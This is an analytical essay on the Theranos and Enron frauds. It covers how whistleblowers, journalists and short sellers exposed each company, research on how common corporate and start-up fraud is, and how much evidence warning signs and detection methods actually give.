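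That same month Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri who wrote a blog, passed his doubts to Carreyrou at *The Wall Street Journal*. Carreyrou found Adam Rosendorff, the former laboratory director, and then Shultz and Cheung. Journalists before him had mostly interviewed Holmes and her admirers, but he spoke to people who had run the tests and could tell him which machines they had used. He also had his blood tested by Theranos, at a Walgreens in Arizona, and by LabCorp. Theranos reported several abnormal values that LabCorp did not.

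Cheung wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015, and inspectors arrived that month, this time knowing what to look for. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its laboratory was likely to cause serious injury or death, according to Fortune. In July it revoked the laboratory's licence and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years.

Theranos fought its former employees hard. Its lawyers surprised Shultz at his grandfather's house with legal papers and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. A letter threatening to sue Cheung arrived at an address she had told almost nobody about, and she concluded that someone was following her. Holmes also asked Rupert Murdoch, who controlled the *Journal* and had invested about $125 million in Theranos, to interfere with the story. He declined, and he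 later lost nearly all of the money.

### How Enron was exposed

The first public doubts about Enron came from people reading its filings. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil wrote in the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* that energy traders, including Enron, were reporting large profits based on their own estimates of what long-term contracts were worth. A friend pointed the article out to Jim Chanos, who ran a fund that specialised in short selling. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, then profits if the price falls before he buys them back.

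Chanos later told Congress he had found that Enron earned only about 7% a year on the money invested in it, and he thought that money cost the company more than that. He also saw that its executives were selling their shares. He and his colleagues repeatedly read the notes about deals with a partnership run by a senior officer, but could not work out what they meant. In November 2000 he began betting against the stock.

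Chanos suggested that Bethany McLean of *Fortune* look at Enron. When she asked Skilling how the company made its money, he accused her of not doing her homework and ended the call. Fastow and two colleagues then flew to New York to answer her questions. Her March 2001 article, "Is Enron Overpriced?", did not accuse the company of fraud, and neither she nor Chanos knew about the secret arrangements at the time. The share price had already begun to slip and kept falling. In October, the *Journal* reporters Rebecca Smith and John Emshwiller revealed details of Fastow's partnerships and what he had earned from them. Most directors learned from the *Journal* that Enron was cutting shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion.

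Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president who worked for Fastow, is usually called the Enron whistleblower. In August 2001, the day after Skilling resigned, she wrote to Lay about the Raptors. She warned that the accountants' approval would not protect Enron if the deals were disclosed "in the bright light of day". Lay passed her concerns to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on some of the transactions. The lawyers agreed not to re-examine the accounting and advised in October that no wider investigation was necessary. Watkins understood the fraud better than any outsider, but she told only people inside the company and a former colleague at Andersen. The public learned about her letter in January 2002, after the bankruptcy.

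Within days of Watkins's meeting with Lay, one of Enron's outside lawyers advised the company that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Enron kept her on, but she testified that Fastow wanted her dismissed and took her computer. Vincent Kaminski, whose research group had objected to the Rhythms hedge, testified that Skilling moved the group out of the risk department because it was behaving like the police.

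### Who usually detects fraud

Theranos and Enron are only two cases, so they cannot show which watchers matter most. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to answer that with a much larger sample. They began with lawsuits by shareholders against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, filed between 1996 and 2004. After removing dismissed suits, small settlements and other weak claims, they had 216 alleged frauds. They read about 800 news articles on each one to find who had first exposed it. In 152 cases it was someone other than the company's own board or managers:

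| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose formal duties include protecting investors, together exposed fewer than one fraud in five. Journalists played a larger role in big cases. Their share of the frauds exposed rose to 24% when Dyck and colleagues weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed.

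The risks of speaking up help explain these numbers. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company and did not expose it. Nearly half of the employees who exposed a fraud stayed anonymous. Among those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

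The study covers only frauds that somebody caught, and it leaves out private companies such as Theranos, which have no listed shares for short sellers to bet against. Nearly all the suits were settled, so some of the 216 cases may have been mistakes rather than deliberate deception. Deciding who exposed a fraud first also takes judgement. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Journal*, rather than Watkins, with exposing Enron. She did come late, but Enron's shares were still above $80 four months after Weil's article appeared.

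### Gladwell's puzzle and mystery

Weil and Chanos had worked from documents that anyone could read. In January 2007 the writer Malcolm Gladwell built an argument on this in *The New Yorker*, borrowing a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from Gregory Treverton, an intelligence expert. A puzzle, such as where a fugitive is hiding, has a definite answer that we can't find because a fact is missing. One good informant could solve it. A mystery requires judgement about uncertain or excessive information, so another fact may not help us work out, for example, what will happen to a country after an invasion.

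Prosecutors had treated Enron as a puzzle with missing facts that Skilling and Lay had hidden. Gladwell thought it was closer to a mystery. Enron had some 3,000 special-purpose entities, each with perhaps a thousand pages of paperwork, and he doubted that publishing all three million pages would have helped investors. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey had similarly argued in *A Pox on Both Your Houses* (2003) that the weakness was on the "demand-side" of the market, among the people who were supposed to use the information.

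Gladwell's best example was a term project by six business students at Cornell University. In the spring of 1998 they studied Enron's public accounts and recommended selling the shares, but their report suggests that they did not suspect fraud. Joe Nocera, a columnist at *The New York Times*, looked up the report, and *Enron and the curse of contrarianism* (Monck, 2007) reprinted what he found. A statistical test had indicated that Enron might be manipulating its earnings, but the students looked further and saw "no cause for concern". They set a target price of $42, only $6 below what the shares were trading at.

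According to Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007), Nocera's main objection to Gladwell was that Skilling's crime was hiding things. His example was that Skilling had left remarks about the troubles of Enron's broadband business out of a script that colleagues had prepared for a conference call with investors. Investors could not have learned what he left out by reading the accounts, however carefully. Accounting Today's *The 'Mystery' of Enron* added that Gladwell had passed too lightly over the undisclosed side deals that disguised loans as income.

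Gladwell was right about part of Enron but wrong about the conduct that put Skilling in prison. A patient reader could see from the filings that the company earned a poor return and that much of its profit rested on estimates, which was enough reason to sell the shares. But no reader could have found the cash deposit that protected Barclays in the Chewco deal, because Enron had not disclosed it. In early 2001, Chanos and McLean concluded that the shares were overpriced, which was about as much as they could have learned from the public record.

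In his reply to Nocera, Gladwell praised newspaper reporters for working out what better-paid people on Wall Street had missed. He wrote that a banker who sees the truth gets a million-dollar bonus, while a reporter gets a slap on the back. But reporters may also benefit in their careers, since Dyck and colleagues found that journalists who broke a fraud story were more likely to move to a better job than comparable colleagues at the same publication.

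## What the two cases share and how they differ

Former employees exposed Theranos by describing what happened in its laboratory, while Enron's first critics found their evidence in its published accounts. The difference follows from what each company lied about. The table compares the two companies on this and six other points.

| | Theranos | Enron |
|---|---|---|
| What its leaders misrepresented | Mainly what a device could do and who had tested it | Mainly profits and debts |
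| The business underneath | A small laboratory service with very little revenue | Pipelines and a very large trading business |
| Whom they deceived | Investors and, by the prosecutors' account, Walgreens and Safeway; patients too, in the view of Balwani's jury | Shareholders and many lenders |
| Who suffered | Investors who could mostly afford the loss; patients with wrong results | Shareholders, lenders, and employees who lost jobs and savings |
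| What outsiders could see | Little, apart from how often customers needed a needle in the arm | Poor returns and profits based on estimates, but not the secret guarantees |
| How the conduct fitted written rules | False statements that no rule allowed | Permitted accounting mixed with breaches of the rules |
| Who had to cooperate | Two leaders and a small number of staff | Finance staff, auditors, lawyers and banks |

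### A device and a set of accounts

A simple laboratory comparison could have exposed the Theranos machine's failings. There was no such test for Enron's fraud, because the company's pipelines did carry gas. Enron's false figures depended on forecasts of energy prices years ahead and on private promises to repay investors, so checking them required the contracts and someone willing to talk about the promises.

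The two cases overlap somewhat, since Holmes also gave investors false revenue figures. Ni Thuama, in *Same fraud playbook*, argues that the leaders in a series of business scandals all used the same methods: they overstated performance, recorded bogus revenue and trusted that nobody would check their mocked-up documents. Holmes's "Pfizer" report fits this description well, and Enron did overstate its performance. But most frauds on investors would fit it too, and it doesn't help an investor decide whether to have a chemist test the technology or an accountant check the books.

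Enron had a real business, though not necessarily a healthy one. The bankruptcy court appointed an examiner to investigate the company's special-purpose entities. *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (Batson, 2003) noted that the main trading division reported operating income equal to only 1.8% of its $93.3 billion in revenue in 2000. In 1998 Enron budgeted $772.5 million for investments but spent over $5.8 billion. It put about $1.2 billion into a power station in India, where work stopped before it was complete, and another $1.2 billion into a water business that lost much of its value.

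Enron's own advisers later concluded that it had been insolvent by the end of 1999, meaning roughly that it owed more than its assets were worth. They had a reason to favor an early date, because it could help the bankrupt company recover payments it had made to others. But if they were right, Enron was already insolvent when its share price peaked.

### Victims and accomplices

Enron did much more financial damage to ordinary people. Its 59,000 stockholders, including many pension funds, lost nearly everything they had invested, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Many employees lost their jobs and their retirement savings at the same time. Theranos had far fewer investors, and the ones Holmes's judge considered had confirmed they could bear a total loss. But a wrong blood test result can injure someone who has never invested in anything, which false accounts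 can't do directly. Theranos is therefore the more useful comparison when the concern is a dangerous product rather than people's savings, for which Enron is more useful.

The accounting fraud at Enron also needed many more helpers than the fraud at Theranos. Batson counted six accounting techniques and hundreds of transactions. One technique was the "prepay", in which a bank paid Enron in advance for a commodity such as gas. In the prepays that Toronto Dominion, a Canadian bank, arranged with Enron, no commodity or price risk changed hands, and Enron had to repay the money. These prepays were loans, but Enron did not report them as debt.

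Toronto Dominion completed six prepays with Enron, worth about $2 billion, between December 1998 and December 2000. A bank employee wrote in an email that "we've been warned about the balance-sheet games at least twice" in recent months. The bank was earning a 39% return on the capital it committed to Enron, while its target for corporate customers was 20%. Batson, the examiner, thought a court could find that Toronto Dominion had helped Enron's officers breach their duties.

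Bethany McLean described the same pattern more broadly in Marketplace's *The Enron scandal* (2021). She said many people knew something was going on but were making too much money to speak up. Approval from Enron's board, accountants and lawyers also made the company harder to question. McLean had noticed Fastow's partnerships before she wrote her 2001 article, but she left them out because all three groups had approved them and she assumed she wasn't sophisticated enough to understand them.

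Holmes relied more than Enron's executives did on restricting what people could see. Her investors didn't need to be complicit, because they never saw which machine tested their blood. An employee who had watched the Edison fail its quality checks could expose a devastating problem to a reporter in one sentence. At Enron, a Toronto Dominion banker could have revealed $2 billion of disguised loans and still known little about the Raptors.

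### How far each company followed the rules

Skilling drank champagne when the SEC allowed Enron to mark its long-term energy contracts to market, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we shouldn’t borrow money from the future* (2015). Enron therefore had a regulator's permission for the method, though not for dishonest estimates, whereas Holmes had no permission to put Pfizer's logo on a report that Pfizer had not written.

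McLean told Marketplace that Enron treated the existing rules as "a roadmap of the possible" and that much of what it did was legal. But Batson, the examiner, reviewed nearly all of Enron's important deals with special-purpose entities and concluded that the company had manipulated its financial statements in violation of accounting rules and had failed to disclose the deals properly. McLean's description fits Enron's choice of accounting methods better than the way it used them.

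For an outsider worried about a company like Theranos, one false statement about the present may be enough to establish the deception. At a company like Enron, each transaction might have a lawyer's letter and an accountant's approval, so the outsider has to ask whether the accounts as a whole give a fair picture.

### Habryka's account of purchased creditworthiness

Some people think that big frauds share a common mechanism despite such differences. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, proposes one in *Don't let people buy credit with borrowed funds* (2025).

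His account starts with someone who controls other people's money, perhaps as loans, deposits or investments. They spend some of it on looking like a good person to entrust with money. This brings in more money, and they spend some of that the same way. The cycle continues until something like a market shock makes people reconsider, and then it collapses.

The cycle can grow only if each dollar spent on the founder's reputation brings in more than a dollar. Suppose a founder raises $1 million and spends $200,000 on a campaign about how trustworthy she is. If the campaign attracts another $3 million, she can run a larger one. Investors now have $4 million at stake, but the campaign hasn't made her product more likely to work.

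Habryka is worried about money that buys only a better reputation. He doesn't object to ordinary advertising, which tells customers about a product, or to spending that leaves a company with useful equipment or skills. He also argues that people caught in such a cycle become desperate to control what others say about them, because they lose everything if people stop believing in them. By then they may already face prison, so a larger fraud adds little to what they stand to lose.

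In Habryka's account of Theranos, Holmes used investors' money to recruit people with strong reputations, whose endorsements attracted more investment. He mistakenly calls the product medical imaging instead of blood testing, but this doesn't affect his argument. His description of Enron would make it a Ponzi scheme, because he says the company used money from new investors to pay large returns to earlier ones until it ran out of new investors.

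### The objections

A commenter on the essay objected that Enron was not a Ponzi scheme. The commenter thought Enron's main wrong was moving from delivering energy to making long-term deals whose value it could estimate almost as it liked. In the commenter's view, this was a single change of business rather than a repeating cycle, and the salesmen's bonuses might have caused the bad estimates without any plan from the top. When executives discovered the problem, they did something more like a Ponzi scheme, but the commenter considered the couple of billion dollars involved insignificant.

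The commenter is right that Enron was not a Ponzi scheme. A Ponzi scheme needs a constant supply of new investors' money, but Enron was reluctant to issue new shares. Shareholders who made large profits mostly did so by selling to other investors at a higher price. However, the commenter's phrase "rounding error" seems too dismissive, because one bank's disguised loans came to about $2 billion.

The same commenter criticised one of Habryka's warning signs, a rapid increase in spending on publicity. The commenter argued that a sign based on speed would have identified neither company, because Theranos lasted ten years (in fact about fifteen) and Enron fifteen. But a company can exist for years before it suddenly starts promoting itself. Theranos was ten years old when it began selling tests in Walgreens, and the business school IMD describes heavy press coverage of Holmes after she unveiled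 the device. Testing the sign properly would require both companies' annual publicity budgets.

Habryka's replies to this commenter were about FTX, a failed crypto exchange that people also cite as a famous fraud. He said FTX's advertising had grown along with its losses. That may be a good defence of the sign in FTX's case, but it doesn't support his description of Enron. In a reply to someone else, he again said that Enron made payouts to shareholders and assured future investors that they would receive the same.

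Another commenter argued that honest start-ups go through the same cycle, since they also have to spend early money to attract more. On this view, Holmes differed from other founders in how badly she lied. Habryka called this "not a crazy view". The objection is a serious problem for anyone using the cycle to detect fraud, because an outsider usually can't tell whether a young company is wasting its money on reputation or building something that will work.

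### What survives for each company

Part of the mechanism fits Theranos well. *Lying for Money*, a book on fraud by the market analyst Dan Davies, describes how people rely on checks they assume others have done. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of the book, applies this to Theranos, which raised $500,000, then $5.8 million, then $9.1 million. Investors in the next round could easily assume that earlier investors had checked the company carefully. Each round made the company look more creditworthy, as Habryka's account predicts, but Holmes didn't have to spend the money to get that effect.

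The famous directors fit his account better. A third commenter said that Henry Kissinger and Bill Frist had lent Theranos their reputations because they expected to gain financially. But Daniel Mosley's best evidence for the technology was the false Pfizer report, and a logo is very easy to add to a document. The directors' reputations help explain why investors were willing to listen to Holmes, but her lies did much to persuade them. Theranos's collapse also fits his account less well, because a newspaper and government inspectors brought the company down without any market shock.

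Enron's credit rating, which Habryka didn't mention, is the part of the Enron comparison that still holds. *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), by the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, reports that Greg Whalley, a former president of Enron, told Senate investigators that its "business model [did not] exist below investment grade". Below that level, many of Enron's contracts would have required it to put up large amounts of cash or would have gone into default.

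Enron used investors' and lenders' money to keep looking creditworthy. It paid banks well for loans that did not appear as debt, which protected the credit rating it needed to keep trading and borrowing. In litigation after the bankruptcy, an expert witness, Dr. Bernheim, argued that honest reporting would probably have cost Enron its investment-grade rating well before November 2001, and that an earlier reckoning would have saved creditors billions of dollars. The source for this is *Case Study Enron*, the consultancy Bates White's account of its own work on the case, so it presents one side's argument. Even so, Enron's borrowing is a much better example of purchased creditworthiness than the dividends in Habryka's essay.

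Enron also bought reputation in more familiar ways. It ran television commercials with the slogan "Ask Why", paid to have its name on a sports stadium and courted politicians, according to Bunk's *FTX’s Downfall Shows the Problems Exposed by Enron Have Only Gotten Worse*. Soon after the bankruptcy, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said in the *Federal Reserve Board's semiannual monetary policy report to the Congress* (2002) that Enron's market value rested largely on "capitalized reputation", which, unlike a factory, can vanish overnight. But he also blamed an old-fashioned excess of debt. Much of the borrowed money went into power stations and water systems, which were poor investments but not attempts to buy a reputation.

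### Two kinds of failure

Davies sorts frauds into four types, and Theranos and Enron seem to belong to different ones. Counterfeiting, in his broad sense, means passing something off as what it is not. *Your Book Review* gives a fake blood-testing device as an example. Davies compares faking a technology to "salting a gold assay", as quoted in *Some Thoughts on Davies’ “Lying for Money” (2018)*. Salting an assay means planting gold dust in rock samples so that a worthless mine looks rich. An honest laboratory can still report gold from these samples, much as the commercial analysers at Theranos could give a visitor an accurate result.

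In a control fraud, managers use fictitious profits to take money out of a company through ordinary salaries, bonuses and share options. This describes much of Enron. Batson found that its officers' pay rose with reported earnings, reported cash flow and the share price, so they had a reason to want deals that improved the figures even if they made no business sense. The concept fits Theranos poorly because Holmes never sold a share.

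A company can therefore closely resemble one of the two and not the other at all. A maker of hearing aids might fake its test results but keep honest books. A supermarket chain might hide its debts while selling good food at a fair price in every shop. Its customers would not learn about the debts by shopping there, so someone who has checked that a company's product works still has to check its accounts.

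## Warning signs and how much each one tells

Most outsiders can't test a company's product in a laboratory or read the contracts behind its accounts, so they look for warning signs, such as secrecy or a founder whom nobody can fire. A feature is a warning sign only if deceptive companies show it more often than honest ones. How much it should worry you depends on how much more often they show it and how common deception is, but lists of red flags usually leave out both numbers.

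### The arithmetic of a warning sign

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies are deceptive, and that 60% of the deceptive companies are secretive, compared with 30% of the honest ones. The base rate, the chance that a company is deceptive before you know anything else about it, is 10%. Of the 330 secretive companies, 60 are deceptive and 270 are honest, so a secretive company has an 18% chance of being deceptive. That is nearly double the base rate, but more than four in five secretive companies are still honest.

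Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 companies are deceptive. The same sign appears at 6 deceptive companies and 297 honest ones, so the chance that a company showing it is deceptive falls to 2%.

Dividing 60% by 30% gives a likelihood ratio of 2. A feature with a ratio of 1 is useless as a warning sign, even if every fraud in history had it. Every fraudulent company has a bank account, for example, but so does every honest one. Multiplying the odds of deception by the ratio is also a quick way to update them. With a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 2 to 9, which is again a probability of 18%.

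Multiplying the ratios works only if the signs are unrelated. Three unrelated signs, each with a ratio of 2, would raise the odds to 8 to 9, or 47%. But a founder who controls the votes also finds it easier to keep secrets and dismiss critics, so these three signs tend to occur together. Seeing all three may raise the odds little more than seeing one.

The absence of a sign is also evidence, though often weak. In the first example, 40 of the 670 companies that are not secretive are deceptive, so openness lowers the chance of deception only from 10% to 6%.

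### How common fraud is among large companies

The base rate of corporate fraud is hard to estimate because, as Luigi Zingales put it in Fortune (2023), "the only thing you observe is the crimes that are caught". Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, addressed this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers searched their accounts for similar frauds. The researchers counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, and compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies.

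In a hypothetical case, the extra scrutiny exposes fraud at 6% of the former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 2% of the other companies. If the two groups are equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny finds every fraud, then ordinary scrutiny catches a third of all frauds. The best estimate from the real data was also a third, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. Between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies in an average year were committing a fraud that was eventually caught. Dividing 3.4% by a third gives about 10% of large companies committing fraud each year, with a margin of error from 7% to 14%.

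Both assumptions are open to doubt. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies in the years before the collapse, although what Andersen had approved at Enron raises that possibility. They also found no reliable difference between the two groups when they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true figure is above 10%, so they call their estimate a lower bound.

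The 10% estimate could also be too high. "Fraud" here mostly means a shareholder lawsuit that the company settled, so no court had established that anyone meant to deceive. One case involved the auction house Sotheby's, which had not told its shareholders that it was fixing prices with a competitor. Auditors and lawyers may also have treated honest mistakes at former Andersen clients more harshly than the same mistakes at other companies, which would exaggerate how much ordinary scrutiny misses. The estimate also depends on how fraud is defined. The one-third detection rate comes from accounting problems. When the researchers used the 47% rate for shareholder lawsuits instead, the estimate fell to about 7%. When they counted every accounting violation more serious than a clerical error, it rose to 41%.

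A reasonable starting estimate is a 10% chance that a large listed American company was committing fraud around 2000. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, but the researchers could not say whether that reduced fraud. Theranos was never listed, and start-ups need a separate estimate.

### Fraud in venture-backed start-ups

*Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026) collects 614 cases of alleged fraud at American start-ups founded since 2000 and funded by venture capital firms. Among venture-backed start-ups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had faced an allegation. *YCombinator fraud rates* gives a similar estimate, 1% to 2%, for companies worth at least $100 million and backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator.

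These figures count only alleged frauds, whereas the 10% for large companies includes an estimate of undetected ones, so they don't show that start-ups are more honest. If people catch a third of start-up frauds, as they do at large companies, the true share is nearer 6%. It may well be higher, since private companies publish so little.

A fairer comparison is between newly listed companies, because they all face similar scrutiny. Dyck and colleagues found that 8.6% of newly listed companies with venture backing faced a shareholder lawsuit over conduct within two years of listing, compared with 3.4% of other newly listed companies. Most of the gap remained after they allowed for industry, size and growth.

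Start-ups that first raised money in a boom were also more likely to face an allegation later, probably because investors competing for a deal check less, as some Theranos investors did, and give founders better terms.

Founders who had faced allegations went on to start new venture-backed companies about as often as similar founders who hadn't, so investors as a whole don't seem to punish them either. Lyu and Shen found that venture capital firms that had backed a scam made fewer new investments and screened them more carefully, but other investors evidently put up the money. A founder's ability to raise another round is therefore poor evidence that an old accusation was false.

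### Secrecy, founder control and famous directors

Xconomy's *Stealth Mode is the New Sweet Spot for Some Biotechs* (July 2014) discussed three unusually secretive biotechnology companies: Theranos, Moderna and Kadmon. It argued that all three had to have some technical know-how, because otherwise large partners such as Walgreens would not have signed up. That was right about Moderna, whose COVID-19 vaccine prevented about 94% of cases in its main trial, and about Kadmon, which won approval for a drug in 2021. Three companies are far too few for calculating a likelihood ratio, but the list is unusually fair because Xconomy drew it up before anyone knew how the companies would turn out.

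Moderna was very secretive. Garde (2016), in *Ego, ambition, and turmoil*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, reported that the company had published no data supporting its technology, made some job candidates sign confidentiality agreements before their interviews, and would not say which diseases its first two vaccines were for. Some small investors had put in money after only a brief look at the results.

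The larger investors, however, had seen all the data from Moderna's animal experiments. Moderna also could not sell a vaccine before testing it on people and showing regulators the results. Theranos sold blood tests to the public without first giving anyone comparable evidence.

Secrecy is probably a warning sign, but a weak one. *Venture Fraud* found that start-ups with gaps in their public information were often more likely to face allegations. Many of these gaps existed because the company had not filed a form that start-ups normally send to the SEC when they raise money.

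There is better evidence about founder control. After allowing for other differences, Dyck and colleagues found that start-ups whose founders controlled the board were 88% more likely to commit fraud than the rest. Founders controlled the board about half the time, so applying the 88% to the overall fraud rate of 1.85% gives rates of roughly 2.4% for founder-controlled start-ups and 1.3% for the others. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3.

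People argued about this sign after FTX collapsed. Haydn shared an article by Rohit Krishnan, a former hedge fund manager, who thought investors should have asked whether FTX had a proper board and an accountant, and whether it had lent money to its chief executive. A commenter objected that Apple and Facebook would have failed such a checklist too, and that founder control can't be a warning sign because the best founders want to keep control.

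The commenter is nearly right about founder control, since a ratio of 1.3 makes it almost useless as a warning sign. Phil Knight kept control of Nike through a separate class of shares when it listed in 1980, and Nike was a legitimate business that made and sold shoes. Krishnan's other questions are more useful. For example, very few honest companies valued at $32 billion, as FTX was, lack an accountant.

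None of these studies measured charisma. The founder's age, sex and education predicted almost nothing, and the rules about control and ownership had more than five times as much predictive power as all the founder characteristics together. An investor would probably learn more from those rules than from the founder's personality.

Theranos's board had no expert in laboratory testing, and The Conversation's *The rise and fall of Theranos* argued that this should have been a warning. It was a weakness, because directors who knew the field would have asked harder questions, but it is less useful for telling honest companies from dishonest ones. Henry Kissinger, a Theranos director, also sat for years on the board of American Express, whose product worked. Enron committed fraud even though a professor of accounting chaired its audit committee.

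### Departures and retaliation

High turnover can mean that employees have seen something wrong. At Moderna, according to Garde, at least a dozen senior executives left in four years, and two heads of chemistry left within a year. When the head of research resigned in 2015, a person close to the company said no scientist in his right mind would leave that job unless something was wrong with the science or the people. Former employees mostly blamed the people, describing abusive emails and people being fired on the spot after failed experiments.

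Worries about Moderna's science were partly justified. The company had put off its most ambitious treatments, which required repeated doses over many years, and turned to vaccines, which were easier. So the departures did reflect real trouble, but the company's technology still worked well enough to make an important vaccine.

Low turnover is not very reassuring. According to the University of St. Gallen's *A fish rots from the head down*, employees at fraudulent start-ups often stay because they believe in the founder or the mission. They dismiss problems as temporary and may doubt their own judgement before they doubt the company. Asking former employees what they saw is more useful. Outsiders learned very little from Adam Rosendorff's resignation from Theranos until he explained to a reporter what was happening in the laboratory.

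Most of the named employees in the 2010 study of whistleblowers suffered for speaking up. But the study covered only companies accused of fraud, so we can't tell from it how often honest companies retaliate. Honest managers can also be vindictive. In 2006 investigators working for the computer maker Hewlett-Packard impersonated its directors and journalists to get their phone records, because its chairwoman wanted to know who was leaking boardroom discussions. The spying was a scandal, but it wasn't done to hide a fake product or false accounts.

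What the company is trying to suppress matters. An employer who sues a former engineer for taking designs to a competitor may have a good case. But Theranos's lawyers pursued people who had told regulators and a reporter that its blood tests were inaccurate, a claim that an honest company would have had every reason to investigate.

### Complexity, refused tests and missing cash

Enron's thousands of special-purpose entities were a weak warning sign, because big companies normally have complicated structures. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, owns insurers, a railway and a chocolate maker through hundreds of legal entities. A much stronger warning sign was that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that traded with the company, which hardly any honest company allows.

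Start-ups can be complex in a different way, by having many shareholders. *Venture Fraud* found that each additional investor was associated with a rise of about 8% in the likelihood of fraud, relative to the average. When there are many small investors, each has less reason to pay for checks and may assume somebody else has done them. However, the average likelihood is low, and an 8% rise leaves it low.

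Refusing an outside test is probably the strongest sign on the list, though nobody seems to have measured how strong it is. The Petrie-Flom Center (2016), a health law centre at Harvard, noted that Theranos still had not released its data months after promising to. *Theranos Voids Two Years of Edison Blood-Test Results* quotes a newspaper report in which a retired executive from Quest, a competing laboratory company, recalled assessing Theranos for Walgreens. "The results were actually really good," he said, but Theranos never let him into the laboratory, and the data he saw did not show whether the results came from its own machines or from ordinary ones.

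Honest companies sometimes restrict testing. Oracle's licences have long forbidden customers to publish speed tests of its databases without permission, but customers can still run the tests and know whether the database works. Holmes turned down even the private 50-patient study that Walgreens's consultant had proposed. A company with a good product has little to lose from such a test and quite a lot to gain.

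Accountants worry when a company reports profits but doesn't collect much cash. The profits may be imaginary, or the company may be spending ahead of its income. Netflix reported a profit of about $1.9 billion for 2019 but spent $3.3 billion more than it took in. It was paying for films and series up front and spreading their cost over several years in its accounts, a permitted and sensible method. Within a few years it was generating plenty of cash.

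Enron is the usual example of profits without cash, but its published accounts didn't show the problem clearly. For 2000 it reported about $4.8 billion of cash from its operations, nearly five times its profit. Some of that cash came from the disguised bank loans. An investor who checked that year's cash flow for this warning sign might have been reassured.

### How well detection methods work

The best-known statistical test for false accounts is the Beneish score, which the accounting professor Messod Beneish published in 1999. It combines eight measures from a company's accounts. One is the growth in customers' unpaid bills relative to sales, because a company that invents sales never collects the money. If unpaid bills double relative to sales in a year, the score rises by 0.92. Another is profit not yet received as cash. If this increases by the equivalent of 10% of the company's assets,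 the score rises by about 0.47. In Beneish's original work, a score above about −2.2 suggested that the company was manipulating its accounts.

Dyck and colleagues report that a later version of Beneish's score predicted 71% of the most important accounting violations in a sample that Beneish had not used to build it. But the score also picks out many other companies, since about 60% of large companies in their data for 1998 to 2000 were above −2.2.

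Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 companies are deceptive. If the score catches 71 of them but flags 600 companies altogether, a flagged company has a 12% chance of being deceptive, up from 10% before the test. With a stricter cut-off, Beneish and two colleagues flagged 18% of companies a year from 1997 to 2005. At that rate, the score would flag 180 of the 1,000 companies, and if 71 of those were deceptive, the chance would be 39%. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different samples and famous frauds may be easier to catch than obscure ones.

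This score gave the Cornell students their warning about Enron in 1998. If more than half of large companies scored above the warning threshold, the students were right to treat the result as a reason to look further rather than as proof of wrongdoing, although people tell the story as a missed chance. Their mistake was to be satisfied with what they found when they looked further.

In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina analysed transcripts of the calls in which chief executives and finance chiefs discuss results with investors. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to the figures for that period. Deceptive executives made more references to general knowledge, with phrases like "you know", and mentioned shareholder value less. Deceptive chief executives also used more extreme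 positive words, such as "fantastic". A model built on such word counts did 6% to 16% better than guessing on calls that were not used to build it. That is about as good as models based on the accounts, but far too weak to justify accusing anyone, because many honest chief executives use the same words.

People who rely on their own instincts do worse than they expect. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies but also took 39% of the truthful statements for lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If 10% of founders are lying, a founder who seems to you to be lying has about a 12% chance of being a liar. Most of the lies in these experiments were trivial ones told by strangers, so judging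 a founder over several years might be easier. It might also be harder, because a founder like Holmes has had much more practice at lying than the average volunteer.

Having some facts makes it much easier to detect lies. Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) gave police trainees evidence about a mock theft and had them question a suspect. Trainees who had learned to hold the evidence back until the suspect had committed to a story correctly judged whether the suspect was lying in about 85% of cases, compared with 56% for the rest. An investor could similarly have asked Holmes which machines Theranos used before mentioning a former employee's account of the laboratory.

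### Hindsight and the anonymous comment of 2013

In 2013, two years before the newspaper investigation, somebody posted a link to Theranos's website on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. A few minutes later a new account called medman77 replied, "The company is all hot air." Medman77 complained that the board was full of retired military men with no experience of medical devices, that the patents were vague, and that regulators had not cleared anything. Medman77 also accused Theranos of stealing its main technology. *The company is all hot air* (Trencseni, 2022) reprints the whole comment.

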